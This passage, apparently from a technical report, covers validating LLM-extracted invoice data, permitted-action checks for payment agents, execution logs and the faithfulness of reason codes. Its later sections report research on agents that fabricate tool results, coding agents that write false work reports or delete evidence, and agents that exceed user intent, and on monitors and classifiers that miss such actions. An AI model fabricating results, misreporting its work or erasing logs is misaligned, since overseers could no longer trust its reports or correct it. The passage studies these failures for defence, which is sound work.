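The invoice has more than one smallest repair, since changing the total to 1,840, the unit price to 360 or the delivery charge to 40 would each make the sum work. An office can give more weight to the fields it trusts most, but the smallest change may still be wrong. At Statistics Netherlands, human editors sometimes corrected records by swapping the values of related cost and revenue items, although a smaller change would have satisfied the consistency rules. A model that confuses two columns of a table similarly misplaces several values at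 once.

Fellegi and Holt preferred to check the original questionnaire or ask the respondent, and turned to automatic correction because statistical offices often lack the time and money. A firm with the invoice on file has less reason to calculate a correction instead of checking the invoice.

### The errors that pass

De Waal (2005) explains in *Automatic error localisation for categorical, continuous and integer data* that these methods work on the assumption that consistent records are free of errors. That assumption may be tolerable for a national total, where a few small errors make little difference, but a firm pays each invoice separately, so an undetected error in one can lead to a wrong payment.

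The share of wrong records among those that pass depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of all records that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong records that the rules catch, and *f* the share of correct records that they flag by mistake. Of all records, *e*(1 − *d*) are wrong and pass, while (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) are correct and pass. The share of wrong records among those that pass is therefore

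*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

For 1,000 records with *e* = 10%, *d* = 40% and *f* = 2%, the numbers are as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Correct | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

Of the 942 records that pass, 60 are wrong. Passing therefore reduces the chance of an error from 10% to 6.4%, which is less than a reviewer might expect. Rules that caught 80% of errors would reduce the error rate among passing records to 2.2%. Eliminating every false alarm would save the reviewer some work but leave that rate at about 6.3%.

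### Retrying until the record passes

When a record fails, many systems ask the model again before showing the record to anyone. The code in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), for example, allows up to three repairs after the first attempt and keeps the failed answer in the conversation.

In the simplest version, the software discards each of the 58 flagged records and requests a new one until it passes. If each attempt is independent and has the same *e*, *d* and *f* as the first, every accepted record has a 6.4% chance of being wrong, so the 1,000 accepted records contain about 64 errors. Sixty were there already, and the retries add about four (58 × 0.064). That is better than the 100 errors that would remain without the rule, but retrying raises the number of undetected errors from 60 to 64 and leaves no flagged records for a reviewer to examine.

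Independence is an optimistic assumption, because some documents are harder than others. Suppose the model always misreads the same 100 documents. Retrying then replaces each of the 40 errors that the rules caught with another error that they miss. If the rules also reject the true values in the 18 documents that raised false alarms, only wrong values can pass there. In this worst case, unlimited retries would leave 118 undetected errors, more than the 100 the model originally made.

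Hemmer and colleagues' results look closer to the bad case. With one attempt per receipt, Pixtral-12B, a small model from 2024, produced records that passed all the checks for 44% of one set of receipts. With 16 attempts, that rose to 83%, but the share of passing records with every field correct fell from 4.5% to 3.6%. Per 100 receipts, passing records that were completely correct rose from about two to three, while those with at least one error rose from about 42 to 80. The standard is strict, since one wrong field makes the whole record wrong, and a better model would do better on both counts.

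Telling the model which rule failed can help it find the error. For the invoice, the message might be that the line items add up to 1,840 but the total is 1,480. The model could then reread the invoice and correct the total. But it could also change the delivery charge to 40, which would satisfy the rule and leave two wrong values in the record instead of one.

Copying the expected figure from the message is also risky, even though it happens to give the right total here. If the model had read the total correctly as 1,840 but misread the quantity as 2, the message would have given 1,360 as the sum of the items, and the model might have replaced the correct total with that figure.

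Feedback does help with real repairs. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) had LLMs translate English sentences into formal logic and compared the results with translations derived from a grammar of English. The repair rate was 4.8% without feedback and 22.8% with it. Showing the model the closest acceptable translation raised the rate to 62.6%, but the model could then have copied the answer. Reading invoices is a different task, so the pattern is likely to carry over but the exact rates are not.

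*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) recommends reporting where the failure occurred, what the validator observed and, if available, what it expected. The paper found that extra attempts were more useful when they came with new information, but notes that feedback cannot help if the validator misses the failure. For the invoice, it seems wise to keep one check out of the feedback loop. If the model changed the delivery charge to 40 to make the total add up, a search of the invoice would still find no such charge. Keeping both answers would also let the reviewer see what the model changed.

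### Sorting the errors in OrderBench

Results on OrderBench, a test from *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026), show how much a rule's usefulness depends on the kind of error. The test has 300 restaurant orders in ordinary English, a seven-item menu, and a correct record for each order. Li ran four open models on it, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it.

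The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, returned semantically correct records (with the right decision, items and stated constraints) in 83.0% of cases with the prompt alone and 81.3% with enforcement. All its records were schema-valid in both modes. With enforcement, the other three models also returned only schema-valid records, but fewer were semantically correct: 36.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, 30.7% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2.0% for Gemma-2-2B.

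Three of the failures call for different checks:

| Order | What Qwen3 returned | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| "Classic burger with pineapple." | Accepted the burger with pineapple, which the menu doesn't offer | Catalogue look-up |
| "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries." | Accepted the fries with cheese sauce | Rule comparing the customer's allergens with the menu's |
| "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado." | Two bowls, both with avocado | Neither |

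The allergen rule works only if the model has recorded "no dairy". If it omits the allergy, the record contains no conflict. The error in the vegan bowls is even harder to catch, because two bowls with avocado are a valid order. Finding it requires comparing the order with what this customer asked for.

Li counts an order as an unsafe acceptance if the model accepted it despite an unavailable item or modifier, or a conflict with the customer's allergies or diet. A catalogue and a set of conflict rules should catch these errors. With the schema enforced, unsafe acceptances made up about 43% of Gemma's failures, 21% of Qwen3's and 13% of Llama's. None of GPT-OSS's 56 failures were unsafe acceptances, so these checks would have caught few or none of them. Twenty-five of them came from orders with negations ("without onion"), changes to only one of several items, or changes that applied to more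 than one item. If that pattern is general, the same checks will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

OrderBench uses synthetic, template-based orders with no follow-up questions, and Li warns against reading the rates as estimates for a real restaurant. The scoring is also strict, since a missing default size counts as a failure even though it might not matter to a kitchen.

### Receipts and medical records

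Few studies of real documents report enough to calculate how many errors the rules caught. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports that a commercial extractor got 94% of fields right and passed 93% of consistency checks, but not whether the failed checks involved the fields it got wrong. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) checked sums at several levels of an Indian state's budget and could trace failures to individual pages and rows. It had no correct answers to compare the extracted values with, so its pass rate is not an accuracy rate.

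Hemmer and colleagues give the best figures for financial documents. Their small model, trained on receipts, got every field right in 74% of documents in the CORD collection. The arithmetic rules passed 85% of the documents, and 83.5% of those were fully correct. Out of every 100 documents, the rules therefore caught about 12 of the 26 wrong ones and flagged about 3 of the 74 correct ones. The second collection, SROIE, has more complicated taxes and more surrounding text. On SROIE, the text search and the arithmetic rules together caught more than half of the wrong documents but also rejected nearly a third of the correct ones, mostly because of the text search.

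For comparison, *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) combined rules with an LLM judge to check computer-access policies. Together, they sent 73 of 714 policy sentences to review and found 24 of 31 errors. One rule, written for the most common mistake, flagged 11 sentences, of which 10 were wrong. The table expresses these results in the formula's terms, assuming at most one error per sentence.

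| Data and checks | Wrong (*e*) | Errors caught (*d*) | Correct ones flagged (*f*) | Wrong among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORD receipts, arithmetic | 26% | 46% | 4% | 16% |
| SROIE receipts, text search and arithmetic | 83% | 58% | 31% | 75% |
| Access policies, rules and LLM judge | 4% | 77% | 7% | 1% |

Kim and colleagues extracted data from the records of 1,166 patients with suspected stroke. Checks on ranges, formats and allowed values raised accuracy from 64.9% to 74.8%, removing about 28% of the errors. Human reviewers later found errors involving ambiguous abbreviations such as "CA", which can mean cancer or cardiac arrest. A wrong "yes" for cancer passes any rule that accepts yes or no. The figures need some caution because accuracy before human review was reported as 86.0%, yet reviewers found errors in only 7 of 182 randomly chosen records that the software had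 not flagged.

Rules may catch even fewer errors where most fields are categories. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on 49 ultrasound reports with 185 fields each. Most errors in dates and numbers were of a kind that rules can detect, but only eight fields were dates or numbers. The best model was right on 97.3% of dates, 92.7% of numbers and 77.3% of categories. In categories, it had trouble with negation and with matching synonyms to the allowed terms. On these figures, dates and numbers would account for only about 1% of all errors, though this estimate is rough because the accuracies by type don't average out to the paper's overall 86%.

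Passing a check can be much stronger evidence that a value is correct when the documents are uniform. *Who labels best?* studied hospital scan reports that all followed one template. The authors audited 400 fields that a rule-based extractor had filled in and initially accepted as valid, and confirmed no errors, so the true error rate is probably below about 0.75%. They caution that free-text reports or other templates could give different results.

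### True values that break the rules

Some correct records fail a check because real data doesn't always follow the rule. Hemmer and colleagues ran their arithmetic rules on human-corrected reference labels, and 3.5% of the CORD documents and 4.5% of the SROIE documents still failed. The most common cause was confusion between commas and decimal points. In other cases, the schema had no field for a certain kind of discount, part of the receipt was unreadable, or the shop had made an addition error.

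Suppose the supplier had printed €1,480 on the invoice by mistake. A model that copied the figure correctly would fail the sum check, and the reviewer would need to see that figure to query it with the supplier. A retry loop would instead push the model towards €1,840, which would not appear anywhere on the invoice. The record would then pass the check and hide the supplier's mistake.

False alarms also become a larger share of all flags as models improve. In *Dementia-R1* (2026), an audit of test scores that an LLM had extracted from 600 clinical notes found 11 errors, or 1.8%. If rules with *d* = 40% and *f* = 2% checked 1,000 such notes, they would flag about 7 wrong records and 20 correct ones. The audit's errors included scores attributed to the wrong time and three that the model had made up. The rules could miss these important errors because such scores can lie well within the normal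 range.

Statisticians use the term "creative editing" for changing unlikely values that were true. To avoid it, a firm can treat a range based on past invoices as a soft rule and let the reviewer confirm an unusual total and note the reason. Before using a rule, the firm can estimate how often it will flag correct values by running it on records that people have already verified, provided that nobody has removed the unusual ones.

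## Checking proposed actions against a permitted list

If software carries out the action proposed in the invented record, approve_payment becomes a call to the payment system, with a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount as its arguments. Unlike a schema's enumeration, a permitted-action list can also limit those arguments. Software checks the call against the list after the model proposes it and before it runs.

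### Five checks on one call

Suppose the buyer's list contains approve_payment, for amounts up to €2,000, and hold_payment. The software runs the following checks in order and stops at the first failure.

1. Is the action on the list? approve_payment is, but change_bank_details is not.
2. Are the arguments within their limits? The amount must be above zero and no more than €2,000, and the supplier number must exist in the supplier file.
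3. Does this user or task have the authority? A clerk may have authority to approve invoices for one department only.
4. Does the current state allow it? The invoice must be open, with no hold on it.
5. Does the call need a person's approval? The firm might require this for the first payment to any supplier.

Approval comes last so that nobody has to consider a call that the rules would refuse anyway.

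The authority check is easy to neglect because a payment system may accept any call with a valid access token. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that a token can identify the calling agent without establishing that the agent is allowed to take a particular action for a particular person. If a clerk asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, the agent needs permission to read them but not to pay them.

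Under default denial, the software refuses every call that the list does not allow. The alternative is to list the forbidden actions and allow the rest. If someone forgets to include hold_payment in a list of permitted actions, a legitimate call fails and someone will probably complain, but if they forget to include change_bank_details in a list of forbidden actions, the call goes through.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, denies some actions by default. According to its documentation page *permission modes*, if a developer starts an unattended run without choosing a permission mode, calls that need approval fail unless a rule or an attached script has approved them. Anthropic also keeps a list of users' own rules that are too dangerous to leave active in one of the agent's modes. The company concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that "any list will inevitably be incomplete",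 which is a good reason not to rely on listing the dangers.

### Why the check sits outside the model

Surapani and colleagues treat the model's output as a proposal, which separate software allows or refuses. Writing "never approve more than €2,000" in the prompt would be simpler, and the model would probably comply most of the time. However, they argue that a prompt cannot enforce a rule, because the component that might break the rule would also be the one applying it. Training a model to respect limits is still useful, since it reduces the number of bad proposals.

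The review relies on complete mediation, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. A system that follows it checks every access at the moment of use instead of relying on a broad permission granted at the start.

The check must also cover the call that the software is about to execute. Suppose the reviewer accepts a record showing €1,480, but the payment software takes its amount from the invoice and sends €1,840. A check on the record alone would have tested the wrong amount. The model's explanation is no substitute for the call either. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to judge risky calls, and Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from it so that a persuasive justification cannot influence the verdict.

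A check close to the model has more information about the task, while one inside the payment system is better able to stop a call but may receive only a valid token and an amount. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several points.

### What a €2,000 limit catches

The table shows what the first two checks, the list and the argument limits, do with six proposals.

| Proposed call | List and limits | Further check that could catch it |
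|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | Refuse | None needed |
| Pay €2,150 | Refuse | None needed |
| Pay the invented invoice, at €1,480 or €1,840 | Allow | Comparison with the invoice and the order |
| Pay an invoice that the firm has already paid | Allow | State check against past payments |
| Pay €1,840 to a different supplier in the file | Allow | Comparison of the payee with the invoice |
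| Pay for a €6,000 machine in four payments of €1,500 | Allow each one | Running total for the order |

The list works best on the bank details call, which the software can refuse without any information about the supplier because no arguments would make the call acceptable. The list does not help with the invented invoice, because it permits both approving and holding the payment.

A state check would catch the duplicate if both copies had the same invoice number. If the supplier had reissued the invoice under a new number, the software could look for an earlier payment of the same amount to the same supplier, but this would also flag every fixed monthly bill.

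The four payments pass because the software checks each one separately against the limit of 2,000, but the firm also cares about the total for the order. Money is a fairly easy case because the software can keep a running total. Surapani and colleagues give a harder example, in which an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, and the rules permit both. They compared ten families of security mechanism and found that none uses the agent's task to limit what the agent accumulates over a series of permitted calls, though two families partly address the problem.

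An acceptable call can also come at the wrong time. Suppose the software checks the invoice at 9:00, the supplier withdraws it at 9:05 and the payment goes out at 9:10. Running the state check immediately before execution would prevent this. An expiry time on the agent's token might not, because a token can remain valid after its task ends.

A permitted list can't flag a call that the model never makes. In the *TRACE* case, the agent skipped a procurement review that current policy required. The firm could catch that omission with a state check that refuses approve_payment until the system contains a completed review. If the model makes no call at all, no check runs, so the firm would need a separate report on open invoices to catch any that become overdue.

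The list may be too broad. For example, an entry called update_supplier might be meant for correcting addresses but accept any field, so a change of bank details would pass. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that broad entries are common. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Some of these rules allowed every shell command (5%), and others allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python (43%), which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing every command. It is unclear whether those two percentages are of all users or only of those with rules. Auto mode suspends the broad rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

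### The effect of one wrong argument

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how much damage a single validly formed but wrong argument does. The agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In the altered runs, software intercepted the agent's first call and replaced one argument before the call ran, for example changing London to Manchester or one patient's identifier to another's. The agent then received the result of the altered call and continued the task. Gurram compared each altered run with a normal run of the same task by the same model.

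The tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so in most cases a program could recompute what the agent should have found. The program checked which tools ran and with which arguments, what changed as a result, and whether the values in the answer came from the correct results. Gurram also had three LLMs judge the answers against the benchmark's reference texts.

| Pairs and scoring method | Errors in normal runs | Errors in altered runs |
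|---|---|---|
| All 1,085 pairs, program | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| 376 pairs where the altered run had no invalid calls, program | 26.3% | 71.0% |
| All 1,085 pairs, majority of three LLM judges | 67.2% | 69.7% |

The error rate rose by 44.7 points in pairs where the altered call ran without failing. This figure is a less reliable estimate of the causal effect, because Gurram selected those pairs by what happened in the altered runs. The LLM judges missed most of the effect. Their reference texts only described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so the judges could not tell whether a temperature was right.

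The agents often failed to recover. Of 516 tasks they had completed correctly in normal runs, 286 went wrong in the altered runs. In 157 of those 286, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. The agent's own arguments had been correct in 152 of the 157, so checking only the model's output would have found no error in them.

Gurram also tested a rule-based monitor that withheld an answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 186 answers to tasks that the program could score. In the comparison runs without the monitor, 100 of those tasks had wrong answers, whereas withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. The monitor did no better than chance, although some of that gap is noise, since two identical runs of this model disagree on about 15% of results. The error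 rule could not detect the altered arguments, because those calls ran normally. List numbering and parts of dates sometimes triggered the number rule.

These results come from older models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from simulated tools. The harness, the software that runs the model and executes its calls, also made the tasks harder by not showing the agents which parameters each tool expected. When Gurram supplied that information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in normal runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Current agents may well notice a wrong city more often. The monitor failed because a valid call with the wrong argument produces no error to react to, and that explanation seems safer to generalize than the results.

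### Comparing arguments with the request

A more direct approach is to compare the arguments of the executed call with what the user asked for. In Gurram's tests, this comparison distinguished altered runs from normal ones, but partly because of how the tests were set up, so he presents it only as a direction for further work.

For the invoice, the software could require the payee and the amount in the call to match the document the user submitted. That would stop a payment to the wrong supplier, or a payment of €1,480 instead of the €1,840 on the invoice. It would not stop a second payment of the same invoice, because every argument would match.

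Checking a proposed action against a request works only if the request is specific enough. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the company's computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The request didn't identify a job, so the agent's choice couldn't be checked against it. Auto mode blocks such a call because the job might belong to someone else.

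Anthropic uses a classifier model to make this comparison, which lets users make requests in ordinary language but introduces errors. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which did not clearly authorize overwriting the project's history.

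### Reported results without a tool call

The cases so far concern whether to allow a call the agent has made, but an agent may also report a result without making one. Gurram found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B never did it, and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, did it most often. These rates are lower bounds because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge identified.

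The harness was partly responsible. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which the harness executed no tool call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. A firm could prevent much of the problem by rejecting any final answer that follows an unexecuted call.

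People may not notice fabricated results. Three annotators judged 100 of Gurram's runs against the same task descriptions the LLM judges had. The checking program disagreed with their majority verdict in 18 cases, and the recomputed results supported the program in 16 of them and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

Agents also invent results when a real tool call returns nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using tools that always failed. Under the main prompt, the model never misrepresented the outcome when the tool returned an error. When the tool returned "ok" with the requested value blanked out, the model presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for not having one in 45.3% of cases. An agent might similarly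 report that the supplier had received the money if the buyer's payment system returned "ok" with an empty payment status.

Adding one sentence to the prompt cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. The sentence required the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded. Changing the tool to report an error whenever the value is missing seems at least as sensible, because it doesn't depend on the model.

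### Logs that let a reviewer verify an action

An execution log gives the reviewer something to compare with the agent's report. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes a signed receipt for every call, which works as follows:

1. The software that executes the call records the tool's name, the time, the number of results and selected facts from the output. It also stores hashes of the input and output, which are short codes that change if the data changes.
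2. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model cannot forge one.
3. The model writes its answer and cites a receipt for each claim.
4. A program looks up each receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts.

This method detected 94.2% of references to calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts. Basu built the benchmark himself by inserting errors into correct answers, and naturally occurring errors may be harder to detect. The signature formula in the paper covers the two hashes but not the count or the selected facts, so an auditor should recompute the count and the facts from the original output.

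The log has to be kept where the agent cannot change or delete it. In one test in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), an agent reported that a suspicious file had never run, while an independent log recorded 19 executions. In other runs, agents deleted or overwrote the file that would have shown what had happened, but the separate log preserved the evidence. In *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a fresh process also tests the log by reloading the saved record and recomputing its hashes.

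A log entry can be genuine and still not support the claim. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports by coding agents on their own work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. One agent fixed a fault and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". The system had passed its health check but was still running the old version. Similarly, a reviewer checking an invoice might find a logged payment of €1,840 to the right supplier that was for last month's delivery, so they would have to match the invoice number as well as the amount.

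Checking reports against logs takes time, and a model can do part of it. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records behind them. It caught 60% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them, and 87% when given guidance based on the kinds of error the researchers had already seen. With that guidance, about 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

The log for a payment should also show why the software allowed the call. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording the task, the authority behind it, the arguments, the output, the rule that matched and any approval.

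### What approval rates show

Users approve nearly all the permission prompts that coding agents show them. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. The two figures may cover different kinds of prompts, so they do not establish a trend.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are reading prompts carefully. Let *b* be the share of calls that users should refuse and *c* the share of those that they do refuse. If users never refuse a harmless call, the approval rate is 1 − *bc*. This is 97% if 3% of calls are bad and users catch them all, but also if 20% are bad and users catch 15% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which shows that they are willing to refuse things. It doesn't show that they check single commands carefully, because plans may need changing more often.

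Measuring *c* requires inserting calls known to be bad. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary prompt. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Those results are much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97%, but the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. People guarding a real project might take more care. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

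Fewer, more informative prompts might help. Surapani and colleagues suggest reserving them for decisions that matter and showing the operation, its arguments, the sources that influenced it and the alternatives to approval, such as editing an argument. For the invented invoice, the prompt could show the payee, the amount in the call beside the amount on the invoice, and the two units ordered beside the three invoiced. It could also place a button to hold the payment next to the approval button.

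## Reason codes and whether they state the real reasons

The reason code is supposed to state why the system approved a particular payment. The permitted-action list establishes only that the system may approve payments in general. Because reason codes come from a fixed list, software can sort and count decisions by code much more easily than by free-text explanation. A firm might send every invoice coded QUANTITY_DIFFERS to the warehouse and every one coded PRICE_DIFFERS to the employee who negotiated the price. A reviewer unsure about a hold can look up how colleagues resolved earlier holds with the same code.

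A code can also expose a wrong reason for a decision. The false MATCHES_ORDER gives a reviewer a specific claim to dispute, which a bare approval would not. Counting the codes over a few months may also reveal patterns, such as one supplier accounting for most of the price differences.

Routing works as long as the reason code is true of the invoice, whatever led the model to output it. To audit why the system approves invoices, the firm also needs the code to state what determined the decision. Otherwise the audit only shows which codes the model tends to output.

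### What US credit law requires

Reason codes are much older than LLMs. Lenders have long used scorecards, which award points for factors such as payment history and reject applicants whose total falls below a pass mark. In the US, a lender that turns someone down has to give its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces this duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The amendments had two purposes, both of which a false reason defeats. They were meant to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to explain themselves discriminate less, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their chances.

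Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant wouldn't understand how it relates to creditworthiness. There is no fixed number of reasons, but according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help.

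The commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgment. The reasons must come from whichever part of the process the applicant failed, or from both parts if the score was inconclusive and a person then decided against the applicant. This is a sensible rule to borrow for invoice payments, although Regulation B does not govern them. If the model proposes to approve the invented invoice and the reviewer holds it because of the third unit, the firm should store the reviewer's reason with the decision and keep the model's code separately.

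Two CFPB circulars once explicitly applied these rules to AI. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03 addressed whether lenders using AI may rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms "even when those sample reasons do not accurately or specifically identify the reasons" (CFPB, 2023). According to a copy published by Compliance Alliance, overly broad or vague reasons do not comply.

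The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The regulation remains in force, although the agency has since amended other parts of it. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the amendments took effect on 21 July 2026 and, among other changes, removed the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects. Shanklin and colleagues note that the amendments did not affect the duty to give reasons. A US lender that uses AI must therefore still give applicants specific and accurate reasons, but the agency's guidance no longer states this explicitly for AI.

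From January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This should help applicants find wrong entries, but a full list of data does not identify which items mattered most.

### One applicant and two leading reasons

Even with a simple scorecard, the principal reason depends on what the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose an applicant fails a scorecard that includes card use (the share of their credit limit they have used) and recent enquiries (other lenders' checks of their credit file).

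| Factor | Applicant's score | Maximum | Average | Points below maximum | Points below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 20 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Recent enquiries | 10 | 40 | 32 | 30 | 22 |

The applicant scored 40 points below the maximum on card use and 30 below it on enquiries, so card use is the leading reason when points are measured from the maximum. Enquiries are the leading reason when points are measured from the average, because the applicant was 22 points below average on enquiries and 10 below on card use. Both calculations are right. The first shows where the applicant could gain the most points, and the second shows where they did worst compared with other people.

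The CFPB commentary names two acceptable baselines for each factor: the average score among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the average score among all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either. Distance from the maximum isn't one of the two listed baselines, and in this example it reverses the order of the two reasons. The reversal would not matter in a notice that gave both reasons, but it could change which reasons appear if the scorecard had a dozen factors and the notice had room for four.

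The two accepted baselines can also give different answers. Suppose the averages in the table are for all applicants, and that people just above the pass mark average 34 for card use and 22 for enquiries. Compared with people just above the pass mark, the applicant is 14 points short on card use and 12 short on enquiries, so card use again ranks first. Either answer is acceptable under the commentary. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a comparison close to the pass mark, because the notice is supposed to explain why the applicant was rejected instead of approved.

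 Invoices raise the same question: PRICE_DIFFERS could refer to the order, the contract or the supplier's last invoice.

### How the system produces the code

A reason code is most likely to state the real reason when the rule that makes the decision also records the code. If software compares the two quantities, holds the payment when they differ and records QUANTITY_DIFFERS in the same step, only a programming error can make the code give a different reason from the one the software used. The code can still be false if someone entered the wrong quantity in the order.

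Many machine-learning models have no such rule, so lenders estimate each factor's influence with an attribution method. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed one that uses Shapley values, and Shanklin and colleagues examine it in detail. The method starts from an approved applicant's profile and changes the factors one at a time to the rejected applicant's values, measuring how much each change affects the score. It averages each factor's effect over every possible order of changes, and the factors with the largest averages become the stated reasons.

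A scorecard adds up points, so the order of switching makes no difference. The method would return the gaps in the table above, so it still requires choosing a baseline.

The order in which factors switch matters when they interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together raise the estimated risk by 4 units, but neither has an effect alone. Late payments add 3 units and enquiries add 2.5. Whichever of credit history and card use switches last appears to cause the whole 4 units, so each averages 2 across the possible orders. A notice with two reasons would therefore name late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the card use would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the card-use figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

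Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has the opposite weakness. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that US credit law does not settle how to treat such interactions.

An LLM generates a reason code like any other field. In the invoice schema, the action comes before the reason code, so a model that fills in the fields in order has already output approve_payment, and the code cannot have influenced that decision. At best, the code reports a comparison the model made earlier. MATCHES_ORDER is also the obvious reason to give for an approval, and a model could output it without comparing anything. If the reason code came first, it could influence the action but might not. Constrained decoding can move the code further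 from the real reason, as when it replaced UNCLEAR with MATCHES_ORDER.

Experiments have repeatedly found that models' explanations omit what influenced their answers. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. These models are now old, and the rates may not hold for current ones. The problem seems likely to persist, because nothing in how a model generates a reason ties it to the cause of the decision.

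### Changing the stated factor and rerunning

A firm can test its own system without access to the model's internals:

1. Take an invoice that really does match its order and that the model approved with MATCHES_ORDER.
2. On a copy of the order, change the quantity from three to two and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the model 20 times on each version, because its output may vary between identical runs.
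4. Compare the approval rates.

If approvals fall from 20 to 1, the model does respond to the match, but if they fall only to 19, something else probably determines the decision. Reviewers can also change something the code doesn't mention, such as the supplier's name. If the approval then disappears even though the order still matches, that suggests an unstated reason.

The changed order has to agree with the other documents, or the model may react to the contradiction instead of the quantity. A decision can also stay the same after the change because there was a second, equally good reason for it. Suppose the supplier had billed for a third unit and also charged €500 per unit instead of the €480 in the order, and the model held the payment with QUANTITY_DIFFERS. Correcting the quantity would not release the payment, even though the quantity difference was a real reason for the hold.

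Researchers' formal criteria disagree about exactly this kind of case. Shanklin and colleagues compare eight of them and prove that three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of these are easy to apply to the invoice. Let *s* be the probability that the model holds the payment, *x* the full case and *R* the stated reason:

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

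sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

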